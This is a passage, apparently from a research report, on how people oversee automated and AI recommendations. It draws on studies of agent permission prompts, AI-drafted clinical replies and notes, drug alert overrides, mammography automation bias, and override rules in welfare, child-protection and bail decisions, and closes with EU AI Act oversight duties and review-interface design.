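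Whether an agent should ask for approval also depends on how easily someone can undo the action. If an agent spoils a file and the project keeps earlier versions, restoring it may take a minute. But nobody can undo deleting the only copy of a customer's records or sending an email to the wrong person. If one request in 500 is harmful, reading all 500 isn't worth it to avoid losing a minute, but it is worth it to avoid losing several days. If the prompt looks the same in both cases, the user has no reason to read more carefully when the action can't be undone.

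When Rahman and colleagues asked practitioners which rules teams should adopt, a third of the 171 usable answers called for pull requests to include evidence suited to the risk of the change. Examples included a rollback plan, which sets out how to undo the change, and a dry run, which shows what a command would do without carrying it out. A dry run would also suit permission prompts, because "This will delete 4,000 records" is much easier to judge than the command that deletes them.

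Users who don't want to approve each step can let the agent work and interrupt it when something looks wrong. They see the action in context and spend effort on correction only when they object. This works if they are watching and can undo what the agent has already done, so it is a poor safeguard against an irreversible action that takes less than a second.

Approval rates are a poor measure of how carefully people read the prompts. If one request in 500 is harmful, a user who reads every request and refuses only the harmful ones approves 99.8% of them, while a user who approves everything without reading approves 100%. The number of interruptions is just as ambiguous. A user may rarely interrupt because the agent is doing well or because they aren't watching it. To tell which users are paying attention, a tool maker would have to know how they responded to the actions they should have stopped.

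## Correcting AI drafts and answering alerts in clinical work

A doctor who opens a patient's message may find an AI-drafted reply. Accepting it takes a click or two, while correcting it means finding the error and rewriting part of the text. Drug alerts, which an ordering system shows when a prescription looks unsafe, are easier to dismiss than to follow. Dismissing one takes a click, but complying may mean choosing another drug, ordering a blood test or phoning a colleague. A doctor who tends towards the easier response will let wrong drafts through (undercorrection) and dismiss correct alerts (overcorrection).

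Doctors accept most AI drafts and dismiss most alerts, but effort isn't the only possible reason. Most drafts are sound and many alerts are irrelevant, so a doctor who had merely learned how far to trust each would do the same. A study can separate effort from trust by changing how hard the advice is to reject, or by changing the advice while keeping it equally easy to reject. A drug alert trial took the first approach by making the alert hard to dismiss, and mammogram experiments took the second by including wrong AI suggestions.

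### Drafted replies to patients

Biro and colleagues (2025) tested how well doctors catch errors in drafted replies by having 20 primary care physicians from the Baltimore–Washington area each review 18 drafts in a simulation. Four of the drafts contained a serious error. According to Medical Economics' *Pros and cons of AI patient portal messages*, one misspelled a drug's name, one gave outdated advice on COVID-19 vaccination, one missed the signs of a possible blood clot, and one mistook a child's diabetic ketoacidosis, a life-threatening complication of diabetes, for a stomach bug.

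For each of the four wrong drafts, at least 13 of the 20 physicians missed the error, and between seven and nine (35–45%) sent the draft unedited. Only one physician corrected all four. The average physician missed two-thirds of the wrong drafts, according to another summary of the study, PcMED Project's *Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses*. In a survey afterwards, 90% said they trusted the AI's performance and 75% believed the drafts were safe to use.

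These numbers imply that at least four physicians edited each wrong draft and still left the error in. They were already editing, so they probably hadn't noticed the error. The size of the repair doesn't seem to have mattered much. Correcting a drug's name takes a few seconds and the reply about the child had to be replaced with urgent advice, but most physicians missed both errors. However, a study of 20 people could easily be too small to detect a modest effect of repair effort. It also can't show how many errors the drafts caused, because everyone worked from a draft, and a busy doctor may overlook a blood clot when writing unaided too.

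In real clinics, doctors often ignore the drafts. *Utilization of Generative AI-drafted Responses for Managing Patient-Provider Communication* (2025) followed 75 healthcare professionals at a large New York health system for ten months, who used the drafts about 19% of the time. The system drafted a reply to every message, including the 80% that received no response, so staff had drafts to look at even when no reply was needed. According to NYU Tandon's *New research reveals uptake of AI-powered messaging in healthcare settings*, staff could start from the draft, start from scratch or use their usual reply screen.

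Bootsma-Robroeks, Workum and colleagues (2025), in *AI-generated draft replies to patient messages*, found greater use of drafts at a Dutch academic hospital, where 100 clinicians sent 919 replies over 16 weeks. The clinicians started from the draft in 58% of cases but often deleted nearly all of it. Only a quarter of all replies kept a substantial part of the draft. The table compares the median times for these replies with those for replies written from scratch.

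| | Kept a substantial part of the draft | Wrote from scratch |
|---|---|---|
| Reading before starting the reply | 53 seconds | 34 seconds |
| Writing or editing | 74 seconds | 88 seconds |
| Total | 153 seconds | 157 seconds |
| Length of the reply | 54 words | 34 words |

The drafts saved some typing but took time to read, and the total time hardly differed. Clinicians chose when to use a draft, so the messages in the two columns may not have been equally difficult. Still, the comparison suggests why so many drafts went unused. The Dutch clinicians could write about 34 words of their own in about the time it took to use a draft. Like the workers in Huang and colleagues' model, they could avoid checking the AI by doing the task by hand, whereas Biro and colleagues asked physicians to review and edit every draft.

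A clinician may reject a draft without having found an error in it, for example because it is long-winded or because they had already decided what to write. When the Dutch clinicians kept a substantial part of a draft, they typically kept 86% of its words. The hospital's system made them open the draft before sending it, but that doesn't show that they checked it.

Seegmiller, Gatto and colleagues (2026), in *How Much Would a Clinician Edit This Draft?*, estimated the work of correcting AI drafts without observing clinicians edit them. Their software compared the drafts with replies that clinicians had written to the same messages, and counted what a clinician would have to add and delete to turn each draft into the written reply. On 300 real messages, drafts from three small AI models with no special instructions covered 26% of the content of the clinicians' replies. Only 7% of the drafts'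 content matched those replies, so a clinician would have to delete nearly all of it.

This probably overestimates the editing, since doctors can send a good draft even if it differs from what they would have written. Dartmouth's article about the study, *AI Mistakes Can Cost Doctors Time When Writing to Patients*, therefore says only that doctors may spend longer editing a reply than writing one. The researchers have not yet timed them. Tim Burdick, a family doctor and co-author, guesses that drafts will help substantially once doctors have to change less than 30% of the content. Colleagues tell him that drafts already save them about a quarter of their time on short messages.

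In one of the article's examples, a 32-year-old woman had constant nausea. The draft told her that her acid reflux drug might require some changes in diet. A physician replaced this with a question about whether she might be pregnant. The physician had to think of that question independently, because checking each statement in the draft would not have revealed that it was missing.

### What doctors change in AI-written notes

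Many doctors now also use AI scribes, which listen to a consultation and draft the note for the patient's record. The doctor can compare the draft with what they remember of the consultation. *What do clinicians edit in ambient AI-drafted clinical documentation?* (Guo, Hu and colleagues, 2026) examined 713 edited passages in 200 notes by 73 clinicians in California. Most edits concerned clinical facts. Tests and procedures came up in 40% of the passages, symptoms in 30%, medication in 27% and diagnoses in 26%, while only 7% involved tone or degree of certainty. One clinician corrected the dose of an epilepsy drug by changing "Keppra one pump BID" to "Keppra 500 mg BID". The sample contained only notes that someone had edited, so the study does not show how many errors clinicians miss.

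For *Clinicians’ rationale for editing ambient AI–drafted clinical notes* (2026), the same group interviewed 30 clinicians about why they edited the drafts. Seventeen mentioned protecting the record's accuracy. In one case, the AI had attributed a spouse's organ transplant to the patient. Twenty-five mentioned billing, legal or evidential requirements. They added details that insurers demand before paying, or changed "due to" to "likely due to" in case a diagnosis turned out to be wrong. Clinicians have a personal reason to look for errors that could lead to a rejected claim or a lawsuit. They may look less carefully for missing details that matter only to the patient's next doctor, although the interviews don't test this.

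At another Californian health system, 31 physicians tried an AI scribe for two months and rated 356 of its drafts. *Quality of Clinical Notes Created by Ambient Listening Generative AI* (Taylor, Jost and colleagues, 2026) reports that 18% of these drafts left out something the physician would have included, 11.5% contained invented information, and 9.3% included something real that didn't belong. In 5.3% of drafts, an error could have caused serious harm if nobody had corrected it.

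The physicians left about 15% of notes unedited. This was not necessarily careless, since they found nothing wrong with 68% of the drafts they rated. The two figures suggest that physicians often edit notes that contain no errors. The amount of editing varied widely, with one physician changing an average of 2% of the words and another 69%.

The 18% is probably too low, because an omission was counted only if the physician noticed it. *For the record* (O'Kane, Stonehouse-Smith and colleagues, 2026), a review of research on AI scribes, explains why omissions may be hard to catch. A doctor can see a wrong statement in the note, but finding an omission means going back over the whole consultation and checking that each important point is there. At the end of a long day, the doctor may have forgotten the same detail that the AI left out. A recording would help, but some scribes delete it automatically.

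Omissions are also common. O'Kane and colleagues cite figures showing that 1.47% of sentences in AI-written notes contained invented content, while 3.45% of sentences in transcripts had content missing from the notes. Invented content was more often serious (44% of cases, against 16.7% of omissions), so serious inventions affected about six in a thousand note sentences, and serious omissions about six in a thousand transcript sentences. But a transcript usually has far more sentences than the note based on it, so serious omissions probably outnumber serious inventions.

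### How much the doctor's signature adds

O'Kane and colleagues also cite a result that seems to show how much human review achieves. Human review reduced the share of computer-transcribed notes with a clinically significant error from 63.6% to 7.8%. *Analysis of Errors in Dictated Clinical Documents Assisted by Speech Recognition Software* (Zhou, Blackley and colleagues, 2018) reports these figures from a study of 217 notes that doctors at two US health systems dictated in 2016. Software transcribed the dictation, a professional transcriptionist edited the text, and the doctor then reviewed and signed it.

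| Version of the note | Notes with a clinically significant error | Number of such errors |
|---|---|---|
| Software's text | 138 (63.6%) | 468 |
| After the transcriptionist | 32 (14.7%) | 41 |
| After the doctor's review | 17 (7.8%) | 21 |

The transcriptionists removed 91% of the significant errors, and the doctors removed about half of what was left. The remaining errors were presumably harder to find, so this doesn't prove that doctors are worse at checking. But correcting text was the transcriptionists' job, while the doctors had to fit it in around their patients. Half of the notes waited more than 23 hours for a signature. If a clinic's AI scribe sends drafts straight to the doctor, no transcriptionist corrects them first, so the clinic has no reason to expect the 7.8%.

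In one error that everyone missed, the doctor had dictated a prescription for oxycodone, a strong opioid, every four hours as needed, but the signed note left out "as needed". Missing words made up 35% of all errors in the software's text and 41% in the signed notes. This fits the idea that omissions are harder to catch, but the increase is modest, and a dropped word is a much smaller omission than a dropped topic.

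### Alerts that doctors dismiss

Most drug alerts follow fixed rules rather than machine learning, but doctors must still decide whether to follow them, as with any other automated recommendation. A review by van der Sijs and colleagues found that doctors override between 49% and 96% of these alerts. *Appropriateness of Overridden Alerts in Computerized Physician Order Entry* (Poly, Islam and colleagues, 2020) found almost the same range, 46% to 96%, across 23 studies.

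A high override rate is a problem only if the alerts were right. Researchers judge this by having pharmacists or doctors compare each override with the patient's record and guidelines. The table shows the results of Nanji and colleagues' study of outpatient prescribing, which Poly and colleagues include in their review. The last column is the override rate multiplied by the share of overrides that were inappropriate.

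| Reason for the alert | Alerts overridden | Overrides that were appropriate | Alerts overridden inappropriately |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patient's allergy | 77% | 92% | 6% |
| Duplicate drug | 29% | 82% | 5% |
| Interaction between drugs | 60% | 12% | 53% |
| Patient's kidney function | 78% | 12% | 69% |

Doctors overrode allergy alerts and kidney alerts about equally often, but they were nearly always right to override the allergy alerts and nearly always wrong to override the kidney alerts. A hospital would miss this difference if it looked only at override rates. If it made both kinds harder to dismiss, doctors would waste a lot of time on the allergy alerts and prevent few errors by doing so.

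Studies disagree widely about what counts as an appropriate override. For drug interactions, the share judged appropriate ranges from none to 84% across individual studies. The review's abstract gives 95% as the upper limit, but that figure is apparently an override rate included by mistake. Judges within the same study usually agreed, so the disagreement probably comes from differences in the alerts and in the rules for judging them. For instance, doctors often give "will monitor" as their reason for overriding an alert, and whether that is good enough depends on how strictly the researchers check that the monitoring happened.

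Some alerts do change what doctors prescribe. *The Effect of Computerized Alerts on Prescribing and Patient Outcomes* (2025) reviewed 69 studies, nearly all of which reported better prescribing. An alert that doctors dismiss nine times out of ten may still be worthwhile if each dismissal takes a second and the tenth alert prevents a serious error.

### Explanations for alert fatigue

The usual explanation for high override rates is alert fatigue, but researchers use the term for different things. *Effects of workload, work complexity, and repeated alerts on alert fatigue* (Ancker, Edwards and colleagues, 2017) tested two of them: overload, where doctors miss important alerts because they get more information than they have time to sort, and desensitisation, where they respond to a new alert at first and then get used to it. Removing useless alerts would help with overload, while changing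 an alert's appearance from time to time might help with desensitisation.

The researchers used three and a half years of records from 112 primary care clinicians in and around New York. The clinicians received about 1.3 million reminders, for example to give a vaccine, and 326,000 drug alerts. They accepted about a fifth of the reminders but fewer than 1% of the drug alerts, which is below the lowest acceptance rate in the reviews. The researchers could learn little about fatigue from so few accepted drug alerts, so their clearest results concern the reminders.

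Ancker and colleagues found that clinicians were 30% less likely to accept a given reminder for each additional reminder they received per visit, and 10% less likely for each five-percentage-point increase in the share of reminders that were repeats. The number of patients a clinician saw made no difference, and acceptance of six newly introduced reminders did not decline over time. These results favour overload over desensitisation as the explanation, though the overload seems to come from the number and repetition of reminders rather than the number of patients. Desensitisation may still occur with other alerts. In a study that Ancker and colleagues cite, responses to an alert about recruiting patients for a clinical trial fell from about 50% to 35% over 36 weeks.

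The effect of repeated reminders may reflect consistent judgment rather than fatigue. About a quarter of the reminders had already appeared for the same patient in the same year. A doctor who had a good reason to dismiss a reminder in March probably still has that reason in June. As with frequent permission prompts, reading each repeat carefully may not be worth the time.

The effort of complying could also explain part of the pattern, since a doctor who receives five reminders in a visit can't act on all of them before the next patient. Ancker and colleagues didn't measure how long complying took. Evidence from another alert suggests that making compliance easy is not enough. The alert, for high blood pressure in people with kidney disease, came with the recommended order already selected, but *User Actions within a Clinical Decision Support Alert* (2025) found that doctors overrode it more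 than half the time. When they did place the order, they signed it in only about a third of cases. Many wanted to measure the blood pressure again or talk to the patient first, which are sensible reasons to wait.

The response that looks easiest may not save time. In *Monitoring the Implementation of Tobacco Cessation Support Tools* (2023), clinicians took as long to postpone an alert about smoking as to complete it, partly because the postponed alert came back. But a clinician deciding whether to postpone an alert is probably thinking about the next few seconds rather than its return.

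### A drug alert that was hard to dismiss

If effort matters, making an alert harder to dismiss should lead more doctors to comply. Brian Strom and colleagues (2010) tested this with 1,981 clinicians at two Philadelphia hospitals. The alert concerned prescribing warfarin, which prevents blood clots, with trimethoprim-sulfamethoxazole, an antibiotic that makes dangerous bleeding much more likely in people taking warfarin. An ordinary alert lets the doctor continue, and a hard stop blocks the order completely. Strom's "nearly hard stop" blocked the order unless the clinician certified that the patient needed both drugs. According to Penn Medicine, the researchers deliberately made the certification procedure inconvenient. The control group got the hospitals' usual intervention by a pharmacist.

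The researchers counted a response as desired if the clinician didn't reorder the drug within ten minutes. Clinicians gave the desired response to 57% of the 194 alerts in the hard-stop group and 13.5% of the 148 in the control group. At the control group's rate, the hard-stop group would have had about 26 desired responses instead of 111, so the hard-stop alert apparently stopped about 85 orders.

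The alert also stopped some drug orders that patients needed. It delayed the antibiotic for two patients and warfarin for two others, by up to three days, according to International Business Times' *Automatic drug safety system can delay treatment*. None of the four came to harm, but the university's ethics board ended the trial after six months. The board had at first refused to approve the trial because it thought the alert was so obviously effective that giving the control group anything less would be unethical.

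The trial's main measure could not have revealed the delays in treatment. If a clinician gave up on the order and the patient got a necessary drug three days later, the response still counted as desired. The researchers found the delays only because they were also monitoring for harm.

Like the typing requirement in Beck and colleagues' experiment, the procedure discouraged justified rejections as well as mistaken ones. In Philadelphia, the alert stopped about 21 orders for each harmful delay it risked. Whether that trade-off is worthwhile depends on how many of the 21 patients would have bled, which the trial was too small to measure. The trade-off would be much worse for an alert that is usually wrong, such as the allergy alerts in Nanji and colleagues' study.

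The result is good evidence that effort affects decisions, since the drugs and the danger were the same for both groups. But the comparison is imperfect because the control group dealt with a pharmacist rather than an easier version of the same alert. Some clinicians may also have taken the blocked order as a sign that the hospital considered this combination unusually dangerous, and complied out of trust as well as to avoid the procedure. Still, clinicians reordered the drug after 43% of the hard-stop alerts, so many were willing to go through the procedure when they thought the patient needed both drugs.

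### Wrong suggestions on mammograms

Reading mammograms with AI is the opposite case, because agreeing with the AI takes about as much work as disagreeing. In *Automation Bias in Mammography*, Dratsch, Chen and colleagues had 27 radiologists score mammograms on BI-RADS, a standard scale for how suspicious an image looks. A supposed AI system suggested a score for each mammogram. The radiologists had to enter a score whether or not they agreed, so the effort of correcting the AI can explain little of what they did.

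Radiologists at all experience levels were much less accurate when the AI's suggestion was wrong. Inside Precision Medicine reports that inexperienced radiologists gave the correct score almost 80% of the time when the suggestion was right and less than 20% of the time when it was wrong. Very experienced radiologists were 82% accurate with right suggestions and 45.5% accurate with wrong ones. Diagnostic Imaging's *What a New Study Reveals About AI, Bias, and Mammography Assessment* reports that moderately experienced radiologists did little better than the inexperienced ones, scoring 24.8% of the wrongly labelled images correctly.

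These gaps overstate the harm from wrong suggestions, because they also include the benefit of right ones. If the experienced radiologists would have scored 70% of cases correctly on their own, wrong suggestions would account for about 25 of the 37 percentage points, which would still be a large effect for people who had nothing to gain by agreeing with the AI.

Trust in AI seems to affect oversight partly by making people check less. A study that tracked radiologists' eyes found that they detected 71% of cancers in ordinary conditions but only 39% when the AI had wrongly marked the images as clear. AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography* reports that they also looked at these images less. Lijo's AI reviewer also checked less when its prompt understated the error rate.

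Teaching doctors about AI may not be enough to prevent this. *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026) reviews a trial in which physicians trained in AI still followed wrong advice. Sánchez considers the evidence of such harm weaker than the evidence that AI helps with screening. In a Swedish trial with about 106,000 women, AI-supported reading found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 5.0 for standard reading by two radiologists, with no loss of specificity (the share of healthy women correctly cleared). Radiologists can therefore find more cancers with AI's help even if they are vulnerable to its mistakes.

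Clinicians are sometimes more willing to contradict an AI than a colleague. *Human–AI interaction in a cancer-enriched double-reading breast screening cohort* (2026) examined the effect of replacing the first of two readers with an AI. When the first opinion was wrong, the second reader's odds of reaching the correct decision were about twice as high if that opinion came from the AI. For example, if readers overturned half of their colleagues' wrong opinions, they would overturn two-thirds of the AI's.

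These readers may have done better than Dratsch's because of the type of mistake the AI made. It found as many cancers as the human first readers but flagged more healthy women. Second readers can examine a false alarm and reject it, but a missed cancer, like an omission in a clinical note, gives them no finding to check. In the eye-tracking study, the AI's misses even led readers to look less.

The second readers may also have trusted the AI less than they trusted their colleagues. In a separate study, *Impact of using artificial intelligence as a second reader in breast screening* (2026), 15 of 21 readers said they "somewhat trusted" the AI, the second-lowest of five possible answers. But the AI may also have been easier to overrule, because overruling a colleague can be awkward, as it is for programmers who review each other's code. To test which explanation is right, researchers could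 show readers the same wrong opinions, labeled as either the AI's or a colleague's, and keep the readers' decisions anonymous. If readers still overturned more of the opinions labeled as the AI's, awkwardness would not be the reason.

Second readers were more willing to correct the AI than a human first reader, and they overturned a larger share of its mistakes. But the AI's false alarms meant there were more mistakes to catch, and 80.8% of final decisions were correct, compared with 85.0% when both readers were human.

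## Setting rules for overriding an AI recommendation

The radiologists in the mammogram experiments could disagree with the AI without explaining why, but many officials who work with automated recommendations have to write down a reason or ask a supervisor before overriding one. Such rules make overriding the AI more work, even if the screen offers "accept" and "override" side by side.

A time target can discourage overrides without mentioning them. If a clerk has seven minutes per person and a written reason takes three, an override can put the clerk behind schedule. Blame can also discourage overrides. If an agency investigates harmful overrides but blames the system when accepting a recommendation causes harm, its staff are safer agreeing with a recommendation they doubt.

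### Polish clerks who had to justify a change

From 2014 to 2019, Polish job centres used a scoring program to sort unemployed people into three groups. A clerk interviewed each person and filled in 16 of the 24 answers. The program took the other eight from its records and proposed a group. About a third of unemployed people were in the group with access to hardly any job programmes. They had no right of appeal, so it was up to the clerk to correct a wrong group.

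Clerks had to type a justification to change the category, but not to accept it. The software also displayed a warning that it recorded every change, and the ministry could inspect these records. *Changing social citizenship through information technology* (Sztandar-Sztanderska and Zieleńska) reports that 49.3% of clerks had changed a category at least once, but that only 0.58% of cases were changed. *Politics and algorithmic articulation of law* (Sztandar-Sztanderska and Mazur, 2025) gives a higher figure that is still below 4%.

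It is doubtful that clerks made few changes because the categories suited people. According to Sztandar-Sztanderska and Mazur, the ministry had tuned the scoring to produce groups of a planned size and had not analysed whether the groups matched people's needs. Clerks could also correct the program without overriding it. The list of obstacles to finding work didn't include homelessness, so one clerk would tick "too much competition" instead. Some clerks chose answers that would produce the result they wanted, which they didn't have to justify. The official figures therefore understate how often clerks disagreed with the program, and the ministry lost information about where the program failed.

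Sztandar-Sztanderska and Zieleńska say clerks were reluctant to make changes partly because they had to justify them, which took time and exposed the clerks to ministry checks. They had no comparison group of clerks who could make changes freely, so they can't say how much difference the rule made. Their later article, *When a Human Says "No" to a Computer* (2022), also points to wider policy and organisational factors, probably including workload. In 2014 there were 234 unemployed people for every clerk, and that December the average interview lasted 5.2 minutes. Clerks with so little time might have made few changes even without the rule.

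### Supervisor approval in Allegheny County

Overrides were much more common in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, although some required a supervisor's approval. The county's hotline workers decide whether to investigate reports of child abuse or neglect. In August 2016 the county introduced an algorithm that scored each case from 1 to 20. If the predicted risk that a child would be removed from home scored 18 or more, the case was labeled a "mandatory screen-in", and the worker needed approval not to investigate.

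De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020), in *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, studied the period up to December 2017, during which a technical fault gave some cases the wrong score. Workers overrode the mandatory label, by not investigating, in 34% of all cases that had it and in 43% of those that had it by mistake. They also noticed scores that were too low. Among cases with a displayed score of 11 to 15, they investigated almost 60% of those that should have scored higher and about 30% of the rest.

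The fault resembles an experiment, because it put the same label on cases that deserved it and cases that didn't. The difference in overrides suggests that workers were using other information, such as the call itself and the county's records. But every labelled case needed approval, so the study can't show how many more overrides there would have been without the rule. The investigation rate for cases that deserved the label rose from 58% to 71% after the tool was introduced, but this doesn't isolate the rule's effect either, because the score, the label and the approval rule all came in together. "Wrong" here means only that the score differed from what the algorithm should have produced, not that the child was safe or in danger.

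The approval rule doesn't explain all the errors that workers missed. They didn't need approval to override scores below the highest ones, yet they did little to correct those that were too high.

Several differences from Poland may explain why Allegheny's workers overrode so much more often. They had made these decisions before the algorithm existed, and they could still consult the original records. Overriding the label also saved the county an investigation. The county kept investigating around 45% of reports, probably because it had no capacity for more, so supervisors had a reason to approve overrides. Requiring a supervisor's approval may be a bigger obstacle when an override creates work for the supervisor's team.

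### Kentucky judges and a recommended default

The strongest causal evidence comes from Kentucky, where judges decide by phone, within minutes, whether an arrested person must post money to leave jail. A court officer could already tell them whether an algorithm rated the person's risk of missing court or being rearrested as low, moderate or high. In June 2011 a new law recommended release without money bail for people at low or moderate risk. A judge who disagreed had to give a reason, but saying a few words, such as "flight risk", was enough.

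Albright (2025), in *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations*, compared these cases with high-risk ones, for which the law made no recommendation. Relative to the high-risk cases, release without money bail rose 15 percentage points from a baseline of 31%. Part of this rise may have come from judges who had not asked for the risk rating before the law made it a required part of the call. Allowing for that, Albright estimates that the recommendation itself increased such releases by 30–40% among cases near the border between moderate and high risk.

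Albright thinks the recommendation changed judges' decisions because it protected them from blame. Most judges already used the risk rating, so the recommendation should have changed little if it had only informed them about risk. A judge who releases someone who then commits a crime can point out that the law recommended release. By contrast, after a person released on low bail killed someone, a Milwaukee prosecutor faced calls for removal, partly because the bail didn't fit the risk assessment.

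The high-risk cases make it unlikely that a general trend towards leniency caused the change. They don't show whether protection from blame or the need to give a reason had more effect, because the law introduced both, and some judges may have deferred to the legislature. But giving a reason takes seconds, so the effort alone probably deterred few judges. Judges still required money in roughly half of the low- and moderate-risk cases, so they remained willing to override.

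Blame can also push judges towards detention. *Algorithmic Recommendations When the Stakes Are High* reports that judges up for re-election became much more likely to follow recommendations to detain high-risk defendants just before the vote, and returned to their usual behaviour soon afterwards. Rates of pretrial misconduct barely changed, so there is little sign that following the algorithm more closely made the public safer.

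### When overrides make decisions worse

Overrides can be arbitrary or biased, which is the main argument for restricting them. Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2022), in *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, found that 90% of the bail judges they studied did worse than the algorithm when they overrode it, and that most did no better than chance. De-Arteaga and colleagues cite work by Albright in which judges overrode low and moderate risk ratings more often for Black defendants than for white ones. Requiring judges to write down a reason for each override may make them notice when they don't have a good one, and it lets others check whether they apply the same reason to everyone. But a rule that discouraged every override would also discourage the 10% of judges who did at least as well as the algorithm.

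A trial by Meeker and colleagues (2016) offers evidence that asking for a reason can improve decisions. It studied primary care clinicians who were prescribing antibiotics for respiratory infections that didn't call for them. In one group of practices, such a prescription brought up the guidelines and a request for a written justification. In a pilot study described in *How effective are social norms interventions in changing the clinical behaviours of healthcare workers*, the justification went into the patient's record, where other clinicians could read it. If the clinician left the box empty, the record would show "No justification for prescribing antibiotics was given". Unlike clinicians who met the nearly hard-stop drug alert, these clinicians could go ahead without typing anything, but they risked embarrassment.

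Balbi reports in *Interventions Cut Inappropriate Antibiotic Prescribing* that inappropriate prescribing in this group fell from 23% to 5% over 18 months. Most of that fall would probably have happened anyway, because prescribing also fell in the comparison practices. *The effectiveness of behavioral economics-informed interventions on physician behavioral change* reports that the requirement itself reduced inappropriate prescribing by 7 percentage points (95% confidence interval 2.9 to 9.1). The pilot had found no clear effect, but it was less able to detect a difference.

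The trial suited the rule because the guidelines were right for nearly all the patients who triggered the request. In the pilot, the system excluded patients whose chronic illnesses exempted them from the guidelines. If an AI were wrong in one case out of five, the same rule would require many people to justify correct overrides, and some would probably accept the AI's error instead.

The improvement also faded once the requests stopped. USC Price School's *Findings indicate that low-cost interventions could continue to work* reports that inappropriate prescribing rose from 6.1% to 10.2% in this group, while it fell from 14% to 12% in the control clinics. Another group had been shown how their prescribing compared with their colleagues'. Their rate fell from 20% to 4% during the trial and rose only from 4.8% to 6.3% afterwards. Such comparisons may prevent bad overrides without making good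 ones harder.

### What Article 14 requires

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires providers to design high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them effectively. As far as is appropriate and proportionate, the people overseeing a system must be able to understand its limits, interpret its output and remain aware of automation bias. They must also be able to interrupt the system and to decide, in any particular situation, not to use it or to disregard, override or reverse its output.

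These duties were due to apply from August 2026. Mills (2026), in *EU AI Act Deadlines Extended to December 2027*, reports that the EU has postponed them to 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in Annex III of the Act, which include recruitment, public benefits and law enforcement. For AI built into regulated products, such as medical devices, they now apply from August 2028. The oversight requirements have not changed.

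The Polish job centres show why a formal power to override may not be enough. Their program used simple scoring rules and might not count as AI under the Act, but an AI system could easily have the same override procedure. The clerks could change any category, and half of them had done so. A provider could argue that this meets the requirement, since Article 14 doesn't forbid asking for a reason or limit how long an override may take. The opposing argument is that Article 14 requires that people can oversee the system "effectively", and a clerk who has five minutes per person and expects the ministry to question every change can't do that, even if the software allows any change.

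The second argument is stronger as a matter of oversight, but it may be hard to enforce against the provider, who doesn't set the clerk's workload. Article 26 requires organisations that use high-risk systems to give overseers the necessary competence, training, authority and support. An agency that punishes overrides or leaves no time for them arguably fails to provide the necessary authority and support.

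As with drug alerts, the override rate alone shows little. Cases where the recommendation is known to be wrong, like those De-Arteaga and colleagues studied in Allegheny, are more informative. If staff recognise these errors but still accept the recommendation, they have little power to override it in practice.

### Choosing which decisions need a reason

An organisation can ask staff to give reasons when they override a recommendation, when they accept one, in both cases, or for a random sample of decisions. In a hypothetical example, staff handle 1,000 recommendations, 100 of them wrong. They override 90, 60 wrong and 30 right, and accept the other 40 wrong ones. Writing each reason takes three minutes.

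| Decisions that need a reason | Total writing time | Extra writing for an override compared with an acceptance |
|---|---|---|
| Overrides | 270 minutes | 3 minutes |
| Acceptances | 2,730 minutes | 3 minutes less |
| Both | 3,000 minutes | None |
| Random 10% of all decisions | 300 minutes | None on average |

The organisation should first have someone independent check a sample of overrides and acceptances to find out whether bad overrides or wrong acceptances are more common, and then estimate how much harm each does. Suppose that requiring reasons for overrides would prevent 15 of the 30 bad overrides but also discourage 20 of the 60 good ones. Ignoring the time spent writing reasons, the rule would be worthwhile only if a bad override did more than a third more harm than a wrong acceptance.

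Requiring reasons only for overrides therefore makes sense when the recommendations are very reliable and a bad override is serious, as with the antibiotics. Requiring reasons only for acceptances makes sense when the main danger is that staff will accept wrong recommendations, and when an unnecessary override does little harm, for example because it only sends the case to a second person. This takes a lot of time, though, if staff accept most recommendations. When decisions are few and both kinds of mistake are serious, as when a court decides whether to jail someone, it is reasonable to require a reason every time.

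For large numbers of routine decisions, a random sample is usually better. The computer should draw it after the decision is final, and at the same rate for overrides and acceptances, so that nobody can avoid writing by agreeing with the AI. In the example, a 10% sample would include about nine overrides, which is too few to judge individual staff. Sampling half of the overrides would provide more information, but an override would then require an average of 90 seconds of writing, compared with 18 seconds for an acceptance.

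The question should require evidence, such as which record contradicts or confirms the recommendation, since "professional judgement" could justify anything. Managers also need to examine harmful acceptances as closely as harmful overrides and give staff time to write their answers. Otherwise staff will still have an incentive to agree with the AI. After a few months, the organisation should repeat the independent check and drop the rule if the extra wrong acceptances it causes do more harm than the bad overrides it prevents.

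## Designing the controls for accepting, correcting and undoing

The design of the review screen determines how much work it takes to accept, correct or undo an AI output. A correction affordance is a control or procedure that lets a person fix, reject, send back or undo AI output, such as an "Edit" button or a version history. Designers can also shorten the checking that comes before a correction, or make people think before they can accept an output.

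### Showing the evidence beside the answer

A reviewer can check an AI's answer faster if the screen shows the passage that supports it. Worledge, Bensouda Koraichi and colleagues tried this with debt cases in Los Angeles in *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments* (2026). When someone is sued over a debt and doesn't respond, the company that bought the debt can ask the court for a default judgment. Court attorneys have about four minutes per case to check more than a dozen legal requirements, and the filings average 55 pages. The researchers audited 188 cases in which the court had granted judgment and found that 4% had a defect that should have prevented it.

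Their AI assistant marks each requirement as satisfied or not. It first picks out quotes and tables from the filings, and the software discards any it can't find in the original filings. The assistant then writes an explanation based on the rest, with a link to each source page. For example, if the assistant gives the last payment date as 4 December 2022, the reviewer sees the sentence with that date and can open the page.

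In the experiment, 66 law students reviewed 12 cases each, either with the assistant or without AI. On the average requirement, students with the assistant were correct about 5 percentage points more often and took about 37 seconds instead of 49. The assistant cut the time by between 24% and 34% for five of the seven requirements. The savings on the other two were smaller and may be due to chance. One of those two was a valid chain of ownership for the debt, which takes reasoning as well as searching to check.

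Much of the gain in accuracy came from students rejecting fewer valid cases. When checking for minor defects, students with the assistant rejected 18% of valid cases, compared with 31% for unassisted students, and missed 11% of defective ones, compared with 14%. They caught most of the assistant's mistakes but repeated some that unassisted students avoided.

Because the comparison group had no AI, the experiment can't separate the value of the citations from the value of the answers. The assistant alone was nearly as accurate as the students who used it (87% against 88% on the payment date, for example). A study by Nielsen and colleagues, which Worledge and colleagues cite, is more informative about how to present evidence. Among 206 law students working with legal complaints, highlighting passages in the complaint saved 30% of their time with no measured loss of quality, while AI summaries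 alone neither saved time nor improved the work. A reader who wants to check a summary still has to find the relevant passage in the original.

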